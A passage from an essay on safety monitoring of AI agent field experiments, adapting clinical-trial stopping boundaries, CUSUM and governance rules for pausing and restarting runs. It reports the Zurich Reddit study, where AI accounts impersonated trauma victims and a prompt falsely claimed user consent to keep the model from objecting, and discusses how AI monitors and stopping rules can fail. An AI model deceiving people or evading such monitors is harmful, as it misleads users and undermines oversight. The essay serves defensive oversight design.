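Pocock's remedy is to apply the same stricter level at every look, chosen so that the chance of any false alarm over the whole trial is 5 per cent. The level is 1.58 per cent for five looks and about 1 per cent for ten. He applied it to a trial of two drug combinations for lymphoma. At the fifth and last look, tumours had shrunk in 31 of 59 patients on one combination and 23 of 67 on the other. That difference would have been significant at 5 per cent in a single test, but it did not reach the 1.58 per cent level, and Pocock judged the result interesting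 but inconclusive.

O'Brien and Fleming proposed a boundary that starts very strict and relaxes at later looks. *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist group-sequential clinical trial designs* gives formulas for this rule and Pocock's. Pocock's rule stops the trial when the standardised difference between the groups exceeds a constant c. The O'Brien-Fleming rule stops it when the difference exceeds c × √(K/k) at look k of K, with a different c, so the threshold at the first of five looks is 2.2 times as high as at the last. *Comparison of two strategies for initiating renal replacement therapy*, the plan for a trial of when to start dialysis in intensive care, uses this type of boundary. The trial would stop at a significance level of 0.15 per cent after 90 deaths, 1.81 per cent after 180 and 4.37 per cent after 270. The two extra looks raised the number of patients needed only from 546 to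 560.

Pocock's boundary stops a trial more readily at the start than the O'Brien-Fleming boundary but requires more patients. When *Adaptive designs in randomized clinical trials* reanalysed a completed myeloma trial with both boundaries, the O'Brien-Fleming version needed 702 patients and the Pocock version needed 838.

Both methods assume a fixed number of evenly spaced looks. Lan and DeMets removed that restriction. Under their method, the plan states how much of the 5 per cent the trial may have used by the time any given share of the data is in, and the monitoring board can then look whenever it likes. *Early Stopping*, a chapter of online lecture notes, gives the usual formulas. With half the data in, the formula that approximates O'Brien and Fleming's method allows the trial to have used 0.3 of the 5 percentage points, and the one that approximates Pocock's allows 3.1.

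### Weaker evidence for harm

These boundaries mainly protect against declaring too early that a treatment works. *A randomized control trial to compare mortality*, which tested two kinds of blood transfusion in Ugandan cancer patients, used the O'Brien-Fleming boundary because it is strict at the start, which makes stopping early unlikely. A boundary that is slow to act in the first weeks is the wrong choice for an agent run, where outsiders bear the harm.

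Trial designers often require less evidence to stop a trial for harm than for benefit. *Safety and impact of eculizumab withdrawal* describes a trial in which patients with a rare disease stop taking a drug. The trial ends for benefit at a 95 per cent probability that patients are better off than under standard care, but for harm at an 80 per cent probability that they are worse off. *Advantages of Bayesian monitoring methods in deciding whether and when to stop* gives an example guideline that would halt enrolment in any group of newborns once there was more than a 50 per cent probability that their mortality had risen by over five percentage points.

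This is because the two mistakes have different consequences. If a board wrongly stops for benefit, doctors may prescribe a useless drug for years. If it wrongly stops for harm, the trial leaves its question unanswered, but the treatment does no further harm to the patients in it. *Futility, Efficacy, and Safety*, an online guide to trial design, calls it a "category error" to demand a preset significance level before a board may act on a safety signal.

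However, if a boundary triggers too many alarms, staff learn to clear them without reading them, and a run with too many interruptions may not answer its research question. Experimenters can address both concerns by requiring a pause when the count reaches the boundary and still letting staff pause earlier. For example, if the boundary is five errors and the count is four, the person on duty can pause the run simply because they are worried.

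### A boundary that staff can check after every message

Pocock thought continuous monitoring was impractical for cancer trials because tumours take weeks to respond and statisticians are too busy to watch the data constantly. Neither obstacle exists in the shop run, where staff can check a message minutes after the agent sends it. Lindon, who works at Netflix, makes a similar point about software updates, which companies first try on a small share of devices. Faults show up in real time, so a method that allows checks at any moment suits updates better than a few planned checks.

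Abraham Wald devised such a method in the 1940s, and factories used it for quality control during the Second World War. It compares how well two error rates explain the same record. A false message is three times as likely from an agent that errs 15 per cent of the time as from one that errs 5 per cent (0.15 ÷ 0.05 = 3), and a sound message is slightly less likely (0.85 ÷ 0.95 ≈ 0.895). Staff start from 1, multiply by 3 for every false message and by 0.895 for every sound one, and pause the run when the product reaches 20. This product, called the likelihood ratio, is how many times more probable the whole record is at a 15 per cent error rate than at 5 per cent.

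The threshold of 20 comes from Ville's inequality. If the agent's true error rate is 5 per cent, the ratio has at most a 5 per cent chance of ever reaching 20, however long the run lasts. At that rate, the average multiplier is 0.05 × 3 + 0.95 × (0.85 ÷ 0.95) = 0.15 + 0.85 = 1, so the ratio behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with $1 in a fair game. If the gambler had more than a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching $20, he could stop there and come away with more than $1 on average, which a fair game does not allow. If the true error rate is below 5 per cent, the average multiplier is below 1 and the chance of reaching 20 is smaller still.

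Statisticians call a quantity with this property an e-process, and researchers have begun to apply e-processes to language models. *CELEUS* (2026) uses one to decide when an evaluation has used enough examples. *Locally Coherent, Globally Incoherent* (2026) uses one to monitor agents that run with no fixed end date, and alerts an operator when the e-process passes 1 divided by the accepted chance of a false alarm.

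Staff don't need to calculate the ratio during the run, because it reaches 20 exactly when the number of false messages is at least 2.48 + 0.092 × the number of messages checked.

| Messages checked | False messages that pause the run |
|---|---|
| 10 | 4 |
| 20 | 5 |
| 50 | 8 |
| 100 | 12 |
| 200 | 21 |
| 800 | 77 |

Wald's original test also has a lower boundary, at which the tester accepts the lower rate and stops checking. Yao and colleagues advise ignoring it when monitoring safety, and the shop's staff should do the same, because an agent that has behaved well for a week can still change. Without the lower boundary, however, the upper one must be higher to guarantee the same false alarm rate. In an example from Yao and colleagues, where an event rate of 5 per cent is acceptable and 21 per cent is not, three events among the first 11 patients are enough to alert the board. Their figures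 correspond to a threshold of 16, which is the 80 per cent chance of detecting a problem divided by the 5 per cent chance of a false alarm. Without a lower boundary, a threshold of 16 guarantees only that the chance of a false alarm is at most 6.25 per cent. A threshold of 20 reduces that limit to 5 per cent.

### How quickly the boundary acts

For an agent with a true rate of 15 per cent, Wald's approximation gives an average of 43 checked messages before the pause. It assumes that the ratio lands exactly on 20, but each false message triples the ratio, so it usually jumps past 20. Allowing for this raises the average to about 48. If staff check 20 messages a day, both averages fall on the third day. By the end of that day the agent may have sent 480 messages, about 72 of them false. About a quarter of runs pause on the first day and over half by the end of the second, but another quarter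 are still going after the third.

| True rate | Chance of a pause within eight weeks | Average checks before the pause | Sent by the end of that day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Under 0.01% | – | – |
| 5% | About 3.5% | – | – |
| 10% | About 90% | 345, in the fourth week | 2,880 |
| 15% | Nearly 100% | 48, on the third day | 480 |
| 25% | Nearly 100% | 18, on the first day | 160 |

The figures assume that errors are independent, and the average for 10 per cent assumes a run with no end date. That row shows the method's main weakness, which is that an error rate between the two the experimenters chose can persist for weeks. If the rate is below about 9 per cent, the ratio tends to fall and the run will probably never pause. *Trial Sequential Analysis in systematic reviews with meta-analysis* suggests that Wald's test never caught on in medicine partly because a trial whose true effect lay between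 the two hypotheses might go on forever. The shop run ends after eight weeks.

Experimenters who cannot accept an error rate of 10 per cent should set that as the unacceptable rate. But when the test compares 5 with 10 per cent, each false message only doubles the likelihood ratio, so it takes about 160 checks, or eight working days, to catch an agent that errs 10 per cent of the time.

The experimenters can act sooner by accepting more false alarms or by checking more messages. With a threshold of 5, they would need about 29 checks to pause an agent that errs 15 per cent of the time, and would reach that number on the second day. However, they would also needlessly pause up to 1 in 5 runs with a tolerable agent, which may be acceptable because a pause lasts a few hours. If software instead compared every message with the inventory, the 48th check would come a little over an hour into the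 first day.

Neither helps if the checks fall behind. *A safety study of intraoperative radiation therapy following stereotactic body radiation therapy* stops enrolling patients in a group once six have joined, so that those patients can be evaluated before the study goes on. The same rule in the shop run would keep the agent from starting on Tuesday until staff have checked Monday's 20 messages.

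### What a clean record proves

A short run without false messages is only weak evidence that an agent's error rate is low. By the rule of three, if no events occur in n trials, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, with 95 per cent confidence. *Phase 2 trial of palbociclib and ganitumab* states the rule in its plan for a small cancer trial. For example, an agent that errs 5 per cent of the time has a 0.95⁶⁰, or 4.6 per cent, chance of sending 60 correct messages in a row. Sixty checks without an error therefore rule out rates much above 5 per cent, but not lower rates.

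After one clean day in the shop run, with 20 messages checked, the error rate could still be as high as 15 per cent, which the experimenters called unacceptable. To show that it is below 1 per cent, they would need 300 clean checks, or three weeks. The same rule of three applies to rare and serious events. If staff read all 800 messages of a rehearsal week and find no grade 3 event, the true rate could still be as high as 0.375 per cent, which would mean 24 such events in the full run. Hard limits are therefore still necessary after a rehearsal with no grade 3 events.

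### A Bayesian version

The likelihood ratio compares two fixed rates. A Bayesian rule instead assigns a probability to every possible rate and updates these probabilities as messages come in. For yes-or-no events, statisticians usually use a beta distribution, because updating it takes only addition. A beta(a, b) distribution has mean a/(a + b) and carries as much weight as a + b observations. After k false messages in n checks, it becomes beta(a + k, b + n − k). The run pauses when the probability that the true rate exceeds the tolerable rate passes a cutoff.

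Suppose the experimenters start from a beta(1, 19) prior, which has a mean of 5 per cent and the weight of one day's checks, and pause the run when the probability that the false-message rate exceeds 5 per cent reaches 95 per cent. After 4 false messages in 20 checks, the distribution is beta(5, 35) and the probability is 95.6 per cent, so the run pauses. Pausing requires 7 false messages at 50 checks and 10 at 100. The likelihood-ratio boundary requires 5, 8 and 12 at the same three points.

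Thall recommends a much weaker prior, equivalent to one or at most two observations, so that the data rather than the experimenters' opinions dominate the result. This works well for a trial with 20 patients, but it would make a rule that staff apply from the first message trigger too easily. With a beta(0.05, 0.95) prior, a single false statement in the first message would raise the probability to 96 per cent and pause the shop. Thall's own rules avoid this by waiting until four or eight patients have been treated. In a run with 800 checks, the data soon outweigh even a prior equivalent to 20 observations.

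If staff apply a Bayesian rule with a 95 per cent cutoff after every message, false alarms can exceed 5 per cent. As with a repeated significance test, a tolerable agent will eventually trigger the rule by chance. Thall therefore tunes the cutoff. In one of his examples, a trial has 24 patients per group, and a 20 per cent rate of severe side effects is tolerable while a 40 per cent rate is unacceptable. The investigators stop a group if 4 of the first 8 patients or 6 of the first 16 have severe side effects. In simulations, this rule stopped a tolerable treatment 10 per cent of the time and an unacceptable one 70 per cent of the time.

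For the shop run, the likelihood ratio is the better default because its limit on false alarms needs no simulation as long as its assumptions hold. The Bayesian version is more useful when the experimenters want to use records from an earlier run of the same agent. Either way, staff can work from a short printed list. *PIONEER-Panc*, a pancreatic cancer trial, reduces its Bayesian rule to three counts (5 of 10 patients, 8 of 20 and 12 of 30).

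### When one mistake leads to the next

Ville's inequality requires each message to have at most a 5 per cent chance of being false, whatever has happened before it. The messages need not be independent, but an agent that copies a mistake from its notes into one reply after another breaks the 5 per cent limit.

In an extreme case, a bad note makes every message false on 1 day in 20 and the agent makes no mistakes on other days. The average error rate is the tolerable 5 per cent, yet the run has a 37 per cent chance of pausing in the first nine days, far above the promised limit. If bad days are three times as common, the average is the unacceptable 15 per cent, but the run has a 61 per cent chance of having no bad days in the first three. If errors were independent, only 25 per cent of runs would last three days without pausing.

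One fix is to count recipients instead of messages. If the agent gives a customer the wrong delivery date and repeats it in four follow-ups, a sample of messages can catch the same mistake several times. Staff should draw recipients at random and check whether each received any false statement. The two rates must then be per customer. Per-customer rates are higher than per-message rates, so the experimenters must measure the ordinary shops the same way.

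One bad note can still mislead many customers. Raters count a shared fault only once when judging how often the agent goes wrong, so an agent that told 100 customers the same falsehood would look better than one that told three customers different falsehoods. The experimenters therefore also need a limit on how many people a single fault may reach. The shop run, for example, might pause once a fault has reached ten people.

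### Changes in the middle of a run

An agent whose errors were tolerable in last week's checks may have changed since. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) lists parts of a deployed system that can drift, including the model, its tools, user feedback and the rules on what it may refuse. *AGENT-RISK* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) sets out two conditions for old logs to remain good evidence about a changed agent. Everything outside the declared change must stay the same, and the agent must not behave differently because it knows about the change. A provider that updates a model without changing its name breaks the first condition, and the experimenters may not notice.

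When a new model or tool sends the shop run back to its first small batch, the experimenters should therefore reset the ratio to 1 if it is below 1, so that the old agent's good record does not offset the new one's errors. If the ratio is above 1, they should leave it alone. Resetting it then would let them avoid a pause by editing the agent's instructions whenever the ratio came close to the boundary.

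Each reset weakens the guarantee because it is like giving the gambler up to another dollar. With one reset, the chance of a false alarm can reach 10 per cent. If the experimenters plan one change of model, they can restore the 5 per cent limit by raising the threshold from 20 to 40. The test would then stop an agent that errs 15 per cent of the time after about 58 checks on average, still within the third day.

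An agent can also drift with no change by the experimenters, as most of the AI Village's agents did after five to ten emails about their puzzle game. Ten sound messages lower the ratio to about 0.33, which delays a later pause by about 16 checks. A clean week of 100 checks lowers it to about 0.000015, and an agent that then began to err 15 per cent of the time would run for another 207 checks on average before being paused, which is more than two weeks. In the extreme case of the bad note, if nine clean days came first, all 20 checks on the first bad day would be false and the ratio would still be only 7. Staff would notice the problem without statistics, but a written rule should not depend on that.

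The cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, keeps past good behaviour from delaying an alarm. Staff multiply as before, but reset the ratio to 1 whenever it falls below 1. Because the test starts afresh after every good stretch, it will now raise a false alarm eventually, so the experimenters choose a threshold that makes one unlikely within the planned run. For 800 checks at the tolerable rate, a threshold of 500 gives roughly a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm. The test catches a jump to 15 per cent after about 80 checks, or four days, however long the agent had behaved well beforehand. On the bad day after nine clean ones, it pauses the run at the sixth false message.

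CUSUM is slower at the start of a run than the plain ratio, which needs about 48 checks. The shop's staff can run both on the same 20 daily checks and pause when either reaches its threshold. If the agent errs at the tolerable rate, the two together would needlessly pause fewer than 1 in 10 runs. The error rate staff measure at a pause will tend to be too high, which matters when the experimenters report their results.

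### Calibration by rehearsal and simulation

The experimenters should test the whole arrangement by simulation before the first customer writes in. The rehearsal week in which the raters measure their agreement gives a first estimate of the agent's rate of false statements. If the rate is 1 per cent, the week will contain only about eight false messages, too few to settle whether errors come singly or in batches, so the simulation has to cover several degrees of clustering.

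The experimenters then simulate thousands of runs by drawing whole conversations or days from the rehearsal, instead of single messages, so that errors that occurred together stay together. They add false messages until the average rate is 5 per cent, apply the daily checks and the thresholds, and count how many runs pause. They repeat this at 10 and 15 per cent. If too many tolerable runs pause, they can raise the threshold, and if bad runs last too long, they can check more messages a day. With 10,000 simulated runs, an estimated false-alarm rate near 5 per cent is accurate to within about 0.4 percentage points.

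Experimenters can also replay the boundary over the rehearsal logs. Zhao and colleagues point out that a rule that only stops an agent is easy to replay, because the log already shows what would have happened up to the stop. The log must record when each harm occurred, though. In their tests, the highest harm they could not rule out rose by up to 2.5 times when logs did not show whether harm came before or after a stop. A rule that blocks a message and lets the agent try again is harder to test, because no old log shows what the agent would have done after a refusal.

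The boundary is harder to calibrate if an AI monitor, rather than a person, labels messages as false. Suppose the monitor catches 90 per cent of false messages but also flags 4 per cent of sound ones. An agent at the tolerable rate of 5 per cent will then have 8.3 per cent of its messages flagged, and the boundary would eventually pause about half of such runs. The experimenters have to set both of the boundary's rates as rates of flagged messages, which they can only estimate. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* notes the same difficulty with a method that tests an agent's scores in sequence, whose exact guarantee weakens when the score distributions are estimated from data.

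Errors that staff plant in rehearsals are also a poor guide to the ones an agent makes on its own. Dubey (2026), in *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, tested lightweight monitors trained only on healthy runs. On natural failures, they ranked runs no better than chance until someone recalibrated them, and they caught one of three fabrications. Dubey also uses a check that needs no threshold, which recomputes an agent's stated total from the tool results it received. Where the shop's records allow an equally exact comparison, as they do for stock and prices, the experimenters should use that comparison to count errors instead of the monitor.

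The rehearsal should give the agent the same instructions as the real run. If only one of the prompts mentions the boundary, the agent may behave differently in the two runs, and the thresholds will no longer fit the real run.

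## Who may stop a run and who may restart it

When the shop run reaches one of its limits, software or the person on duty halts the agent. The experimenters also have to decide beforehand who else may halt it, who may restart it, and whether anyone can overrule them. A recent experiment on Reddit went wrong because the people who could have stopped it were unaware of it, and those who knew about it wanted it to continue.

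### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers used language models to argue with people in r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where users post an opinion and invite others to change their minds. According to Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025), the researchers did not tell the users, the forum's moderators, or Reddit about the experiment. The researchers posted 1,783 comments, according to The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*.

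In a Reddit experiment with AI-written comments, the researchers who approved the comments also needed them for their study. They later told the forum's moderators that they had read every comment they posted to make sure it was harmless. Yet some of their accounts posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, according to the moderators' complaint in Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). The researchers also knew that the forum banned AI-written comments, and argued that the importance of the subject justified breaking the ban.

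404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* quotes the prompt the researchers used to guess users' age, ethnicity and politics from old posts. In it, they also falsely told the model that the users had given informed consent, so there was no need to worry about ethics. Experimenters can't rely on a model to refuse an improper task if they also control what it knows about the task.

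In April 2024, a researcher then employed at the University of Zurich submitted the plan to a faculty ethics committee as one of four studies. The committee called it "exceptionally challenging" and advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible, and comply fully with the platform's rules. The university told 404 Media that such advice is not legally binding. Retraction Watch later learned that the researchers did not follow it.

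The rules of procedure for the University of Zurich ethics committee, the *Geschäftsordnung der Ethikkommission der Philosophischen Fakultät der Universität Zürich* (2020), do not let it suspend a study or demand data from one in progress. The committee reviews a study when the project's leader applies, and gives a positive, conditionally positive or negative opinion within two months. A positive opinion lasts up to four years.

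Even a committee with those powers might have struggled to use them. In Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries*, the university says the lead researcher left in September 2024 and began the study only afterwards, so the researchers are responsible. Zurich's data protection commissioner said she did not know whether the university or individuals had conducted it. The university nevertheless gave the principal investigator a formal warning, which is hard to reconcile with its own account. It told the moderators that blocking publication was outside its purview, and the researchers then decided themselves not to publish. Reddit banned the accounts and began preparing legal demands.

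Samia Hurst, a bioethicist in Geneva, told Horizons that she would have required permission from the moderators and a debriefing after which people could withdraw their data. She compared moderators to a school's administration, which researchers ask before studying its pupils. But she admitted that she might not have foreseen an AI posing as a trauma therapist. A review before the run can't cover everything the agent will do, so someone independent has to monitor it during the run.

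### Eight candidates

| Candidate | What they know | Time to act | Interest in the run | Role in the shop run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator on duty | Every message as it goes out | Minutes | Works for the lead experimenter | May pause |
| Lead experimenter | The design, the budget and the reasons for both | Minutes to hours | Wants a complete, publishable run | May pause, or end with written reasons |
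| Ethics committee | The application | Weeks to months | Little, apart from its institution's reputation | Reviews the plan beforehand |
| Monitoring board | The logs and the staff's reports | Hours, with a member on call | Little, if the lead cannot reward or dismiss members | May pause or end, and decides on restarting |
| Funder | Progress reports | Weeks | Wants results and no scandal | Makes the charter a condition of the money |
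| Model's developer | Text that passes through its servers, if anyone looks | Seconds after deciding | Wants paying customers and a good name for its model | Can cut off the agent |
| Platform | The agent's accounts and its users' reports | Hours to days | Wants to keep its users and its trade | Gives permission beforehand and can ban the agent |
| Outsiders | What happened to them | Hours to weeks | Gain nothing from it | May end all contact with themselves |

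The model's developer and the platform can each stop the agent without the experimenters' consent, but neither sees the whole situation. A developer could read the agent's offer of a lamp without knowing that no supplier has one. In *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) describe responsibility for agents as spread across developers, deployers, cloud platforms and open-source projects, and conclude that none of them can make an agent safe alone. The shop's experimenters should rely on the developer and the platform only as backstops. They should also prepare for a ban mid-run, which would stop the agent from answering customers who have already paid. Staff need a list of open orders and an email account that the ban would not affect.

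Asking the platform first is better than waiting for it to object. The r/changemyview moderators told Retraction Watch that they gladly help researchers who approach them beforehand, and pointed to a list of earlier studies. If a platform refuses, experimenters have to go elsewhere, and they cannot skip asking because they expect a refusal.

The funder is too far away to stop a run in time, but it can require a charter before it pays. That requirement gives no protection when the experimenters spend their own money, as Andon Labs does at its San Francisco shop.

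Outsiders have the strongest claim to a say in stopping a run but the least information about it. The shop's customers can have something like a trial patient's right to withdraw. If a customer replies "stop", the mail server blocks further messages from the agent, and a staff member settles any open order. Nobody can overrule the customer's withdrawal. Letting a single outsider stop the whole run would go too far, since a rival shop or a prankster could then end the experiment with one email. Complaints from three unconnected customers on the same day might reasonably pause the run before anyone judges whether the complaints are justified.

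### The experimenters or an outside board

Experimenters can act quickly, and they know the context. AISI's own staff ended all its test runs within an hour of the alert. If a message contradicted the inventory because a delivery had come in that morning, the shop's lead would know at once that the message was true, while an outside board would have to ask. The experimenters also answer to the customers for whatever happens, and a group of three or four people may not have the money or contacts to recruit a board.

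But the experimenters want the run to continue, and this can affect their judgment even when they act in good faith. A lead experimenter who has put five weeks into the run may see one more unhappy customer as a detail, while someone reading the log for the first time sees a person who paid and got nothing. The Zurich researchers knew they were breaking a rule and judged their question important enough to justify it. Experimenters can also have a reason to stop too early, since a company testing its own agent may want to end a run that makes the product look bad. The lead in the shop run may therefore end it only with written reasons, which the board sees.

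In medicine, the board advises the sponsor, who makes the decision. This works partly because a regulator can overrule the sponsor. The FDA can place a drug trial on clinical hold, and the sponsor may not resume until the agency agrees. An agent experiment usually has no such regulator. If its experimenters copy only the advisory board, they can ignore it without consequence, as the Zurich team ignored its committee. So there is a good case for giving the board of an agent experiment more power than a trial's board has.

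A board whose members work elsewhere may still depend on the experimenters. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026), a paper on the companies that build the most advanced AI models, proposes a simple test of asking who can dismiss the supervisor and who pays. Its example of a failure is Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that earned millions from the energy company Enron while approving its books. NASA, the US space agency, has critical software checked by a team with its own staff, managers and budget. For the shop run, the board could have three members from other institutions who receive a fixed fee even if the run ends in its first week. The lead should not be able to replace them before the run is over.

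Independent board members can be biased too. One who studies AI failures might want to see a dramatic one, and one who thinks the experiment should never have started may look for a reason to stop it. Fear of blame also pushes boards towards caution, because people will remember a board that let an agent cheat fifty customers, but nobody will complain about the knowledge lost when a run is cancelled. Rosenbacke and colleagues warn that people who face too much personal exposure choose the decision that is easiest to defend, like surgeons who keep their death rates low by refusing the sickest patients. They propose judging a decision by the record of the evidence available at the time, the doubts raised and the answers given, rather than by its outcome.

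### One person to pause, a board to restart

Trial law already treats halting and restarting differently. Under the European Union's regulation on clinical trials, a sponsor that halts a trial because the balance of benefit and risk has changed needs new authorisation to restart it. US rules on research with people require an ethics board to approve changes to a study before researchers make them, except when a change is needed to remove an immediate hazard to participants.

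Requiring several people to agree on a restart also makes a mistaken restart less likely. Suppose the shop's agent is still unsafe after a pause, and each person reviewing the evidence has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly thinking it is fine. If any one of five people could restart the run, the most optimistic of them would decide, and the chance of a mistaken restart would be 41 per cent (1 − 0.9⁵). If two of three board members had to agree, it would be 2.8 per cent. These figures assume that people make mistakes independently. In practice they read the same reports and may be wrong together, so the real gain would be smaller.

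When any one of several people may pause a run, the most cautious of them decides, and little time is lost. If five people may pause the run and each has a 2 per cent chance of doing so needlessly in any week, they will cause an average of 0.8 needless pauses over eight weeks. At two hours per pause, the run loses less than two of its 160 hours on average.

The cost rises quickly if the board is slow. Suppose the shop run pauses six times for all reasons together.

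| Who decides on a restart | Typical wait, in working hours | Lost over six pauses |
|---|---|---|
| A board member on call | 2 | 12 hours, or 7.5 per cent of the run |
| The board, one working day later | 4 | 24 hours, or 15 per cent |
| The board, at its weekend meeting | 10 | 60 hours, or 37.5 per cent |
| A committee that takes two months | The rest of the run | Everything after the first pause |

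Experimenters will be tempted not to pause a run if they expect a long wait to restart it. The shop run therefore needs two levels of restart approval. One board member is on call during each session and can authorise a restart after a false alarm or a minor fault. After a grade 3 event, a sign of intent to deceive or a breach of a hard limit, two of the three members must agree, and they have one working day to answer. One person could become too friendly with the staff, so the whole board reviews the on-call member's decisions each weekend.

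Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a related arrangement for AI companies. They define control as the capacity of identifiable people to detect a serious problem, challenge a decision and stop the system while stopping still makes a difference. They want each company to have an independent internal supervisor who can halt any action on a short, published list, such as letting agents operate outside a closed test environment. The supervisor would not report to the chief executive, and a pooled fund would pay the supervisor's team. They say anyone who claims to have such a stop should be able to name the person who holds it and give the date it took effect, a number others can check, and evidence that somebody has used the stop or tested it under independent observation. They regard a stop that nobody has ever tested as an unproven claim.

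A field experiment can meet that standard with little effort. The charter names the operator for each shift. On the day before the shop opens, a board member watches the operator pause the agent in the middle of a task and times how long messages keep going out. If they continue for four minutes, that number goes into the charter, and the staff add it to the detection delay when they work out how much harm a limit allows.

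The paper also describes the cord on Toyota's assembly lines, which any worker may pull to stop the factory without fear of punishment. The shop's operator needs the same protection, because a pause interrupts their own manager's experiment. The lead may ask for reasons after a pause but may not require them before one, and nobody should hold mistaken pauses against the operator.

The shop run should depart from the paper on one point by keeping the agent off until the board agrees to a restart. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest a short emergency stop that only an independent body can extend, so a stop would lapse if that body did nothing. That may suit a company for which each day of delay is very expensive, but in the shop run a long pause mainly burdens the experimenters, while any harm from a premature restart would fall on strangers. The board's deadline protects the experimenters from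 members who don't reply. If the board misses it, a substitute named in the charter decides.

The paper is a proposal and does not test its measures. Its review of fifty older mechanisms, from football referees to bank supervisors, shows how common the idea is but not how well it works, and the authors concede that governance theory does not establish that their measures will succeed. Three of the four authors also work on tools for reviewing decisions of this kind. The paper insists on an individual owner for each decision, "not a committee", which seems at odds with a board. The shop run can reconcile individual ownership with a board by having each member sign their own vote.

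### What the law requires

In the United States, an ethics board is called an institutional review board. Under 45 CFR 46.113, a section of the federal rules on research with people, the board may suspend or terminate its approval of a study in progress if researchers breach its requirements or if the research is associated with unexpected serious harm to participants. It must give its reasons and promptly report its decision to the investigator, the institution and the federal agency concerned.

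The rules apply to research that a federal department conducts or supports, and the FDA has similar rules for trials of drugs and medical devices. Neither set covers a company or charity that pays for its own shop run. Many universities extend the rules to all their research, and Maryland does so by state law. A private group can also hire a commercial review board, but it can drop the board if it dislikes the board's decision.

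Experimenters could also argue that their shop involves no human subjects because they are studying the agent and not the customers. The federal definition covers people about whom a researcher obtains information by interacting with them, provided the researcher uses or analyses it. The argument is therefore weak when the findings depend on how customers replied, but nobody outside the company has to accept or reject it unless the rules apply. Even a board with full powers may learn of a problem too late, because yearly re-review is enough where regular re-review is required, and the shop run lasts eight weeks.

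Article 60 of the EU's AI Act lets a company test certain AI systems in the real world before putting them on the market. The company needs a plan approved by the national authority, an entry in an EU database and the informed consent of the people taking part. The test may last up to six months and can be extended once for up to six more. After a serious incident, the company must report it and take immediate steps to mitigate the harm. If it can't mitigate the harm, it must suspend the test until it can, or end it. The authority can also suspend or end a test.

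However, the article covers only high-risk systems. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) explains that most agents count as AI systems under the Act but are not necessarily high-risk. High-risk systems are either safety components of regulated products or systems intended for eight listed areas, such as justice and education. Article 60 was written for the second group. The list includes recruitment but not selling lamps, so an agent that chose staff as Luna did could fall under the article if somebody tested it in Europe. The threshold for a serious incident is also high. Serious incidents include death, serious damage to health or property, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, but a customer's loss of $50 would hardly qualify.

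It is not entirely clear whether Article 60 applies yet. Under the Act's original timetable, it took effect on 2 August 2026. Shortly before that date, the EU postponed the obligations on high-risk systems. Gardhouse and colleagues give the new dates as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system. The earlier date applies to the listed areas. Article 60 is in a different chapter from those obligations, so it may already be formally in force, even though the rules that decide which systems are high-risk don't apply yet. A company planning such a test now should ask the national authority. Most agent field experiments are unaffected because Article 60 wouldn't cover them on either date.

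Ordinary law applies in any case. The shop's customers can demand their money back and a consumer regulator can act against false advertising, but only after the harm has occurred.

### Binding and advisory rules

Small early clinical trials often have binding limits on severe side effects. Monitoring boards in large trials mostly treat stopping boundaries as advice, as the CAST board did.

CAST provides an argument for each side. A binding rule would have ended the trial in September 1988, when the count crossed the boundary only because reports were missing. Stopping then would have been right, because the drugs were killing people and patients went on taking them for another seven months, but nobody could have defended that reason at the time.

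This dilemma arises because ending a trial is permanent. A binding pause is easier to accept because staff can use it to search for the missing reports and then carry on. In the shop run, any pause triggered by the hard limits or the statistical boundary should therefore bind everyone. The board may pause earlier, but it may not waive a pause. Ending the run should normally be a matter of judgement, since the board may have to weigh a fault that staff can repair against one they can't. However, a confirmed grade 4 event ends the run whatever the board thinks.

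Overriding a rule can also make a trial's reported chance of a false positive too low. This happens when designers calculate that chance on the assumption that the trial will always stop when it looks futile, and the board then lets it continue. Many designers therefore do the calculation as though the board might ignore the futility rule. The shop's boundary for false messages does not have this problem, because its 5 per cent limit applies to how often a tolerable agent reaches the boundary, and the board's later decisions cannot change that.

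A binding rule also needs a means of enforcement. In the shop run, the software that halts the agent can require a code from a board member before restarting the agent. The experimenters own the computers and could bypass this requirement, but doing so would be deliberate and recorded in the log, making it a much clearer breach than failing to follow advice.

A board can fail by never using a power it holds. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite the Swiss financial regulator, which had worried about Credit Suisse for years and used many of its powers, but never the strongest, before the bank collapsed in 2023. They recommend recording decisions not to act as well as decisions to act. When the shop's board lets the run continue after a grade 3 event, it should write down why, and the experimenters should publish those reasons with the results.

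### Charter, registration and amendments

A charter for an agent experiment needs some clauses that a trial's charter can leave out. It should list everyone who may pause the run, with telephone numbers, and tell operators how to do so without the agent's cooperation. It should specify how board members get access to the logs, so that they don't depend on a summary from the lead. It should also cover what happens if the board does nothing. Rosenbacke and colleagues want every agent to have a named owner and an expiry date after which it stops unless somebody renews it. The shop's permission to operate could expire every Friday and start again on Monday only if a board member has signed for the new week. The run would then stop if the board lost interest, instead of continuing unsupervised.

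The charter must also cover the experiment if it moves to another institution. The Zurich project's committee lost oversight when the lead researcher changed jobs. If the shop's lead leaves for another employer, the run should stop until the new institution and the board both agree in writing to the same terms.

Public registration adds evidence that the rules were set before the run began. Since 2005, leading medical journals have refused to publish trials that were not on a public register before the first patient joined. The registers keep old versions of each entry, so a reader can see whether investigators changed the plan once results came in. If the shop run were registered, a customer puzzled by a strange email could also look up what the experiment is, who runs it and whom to call.

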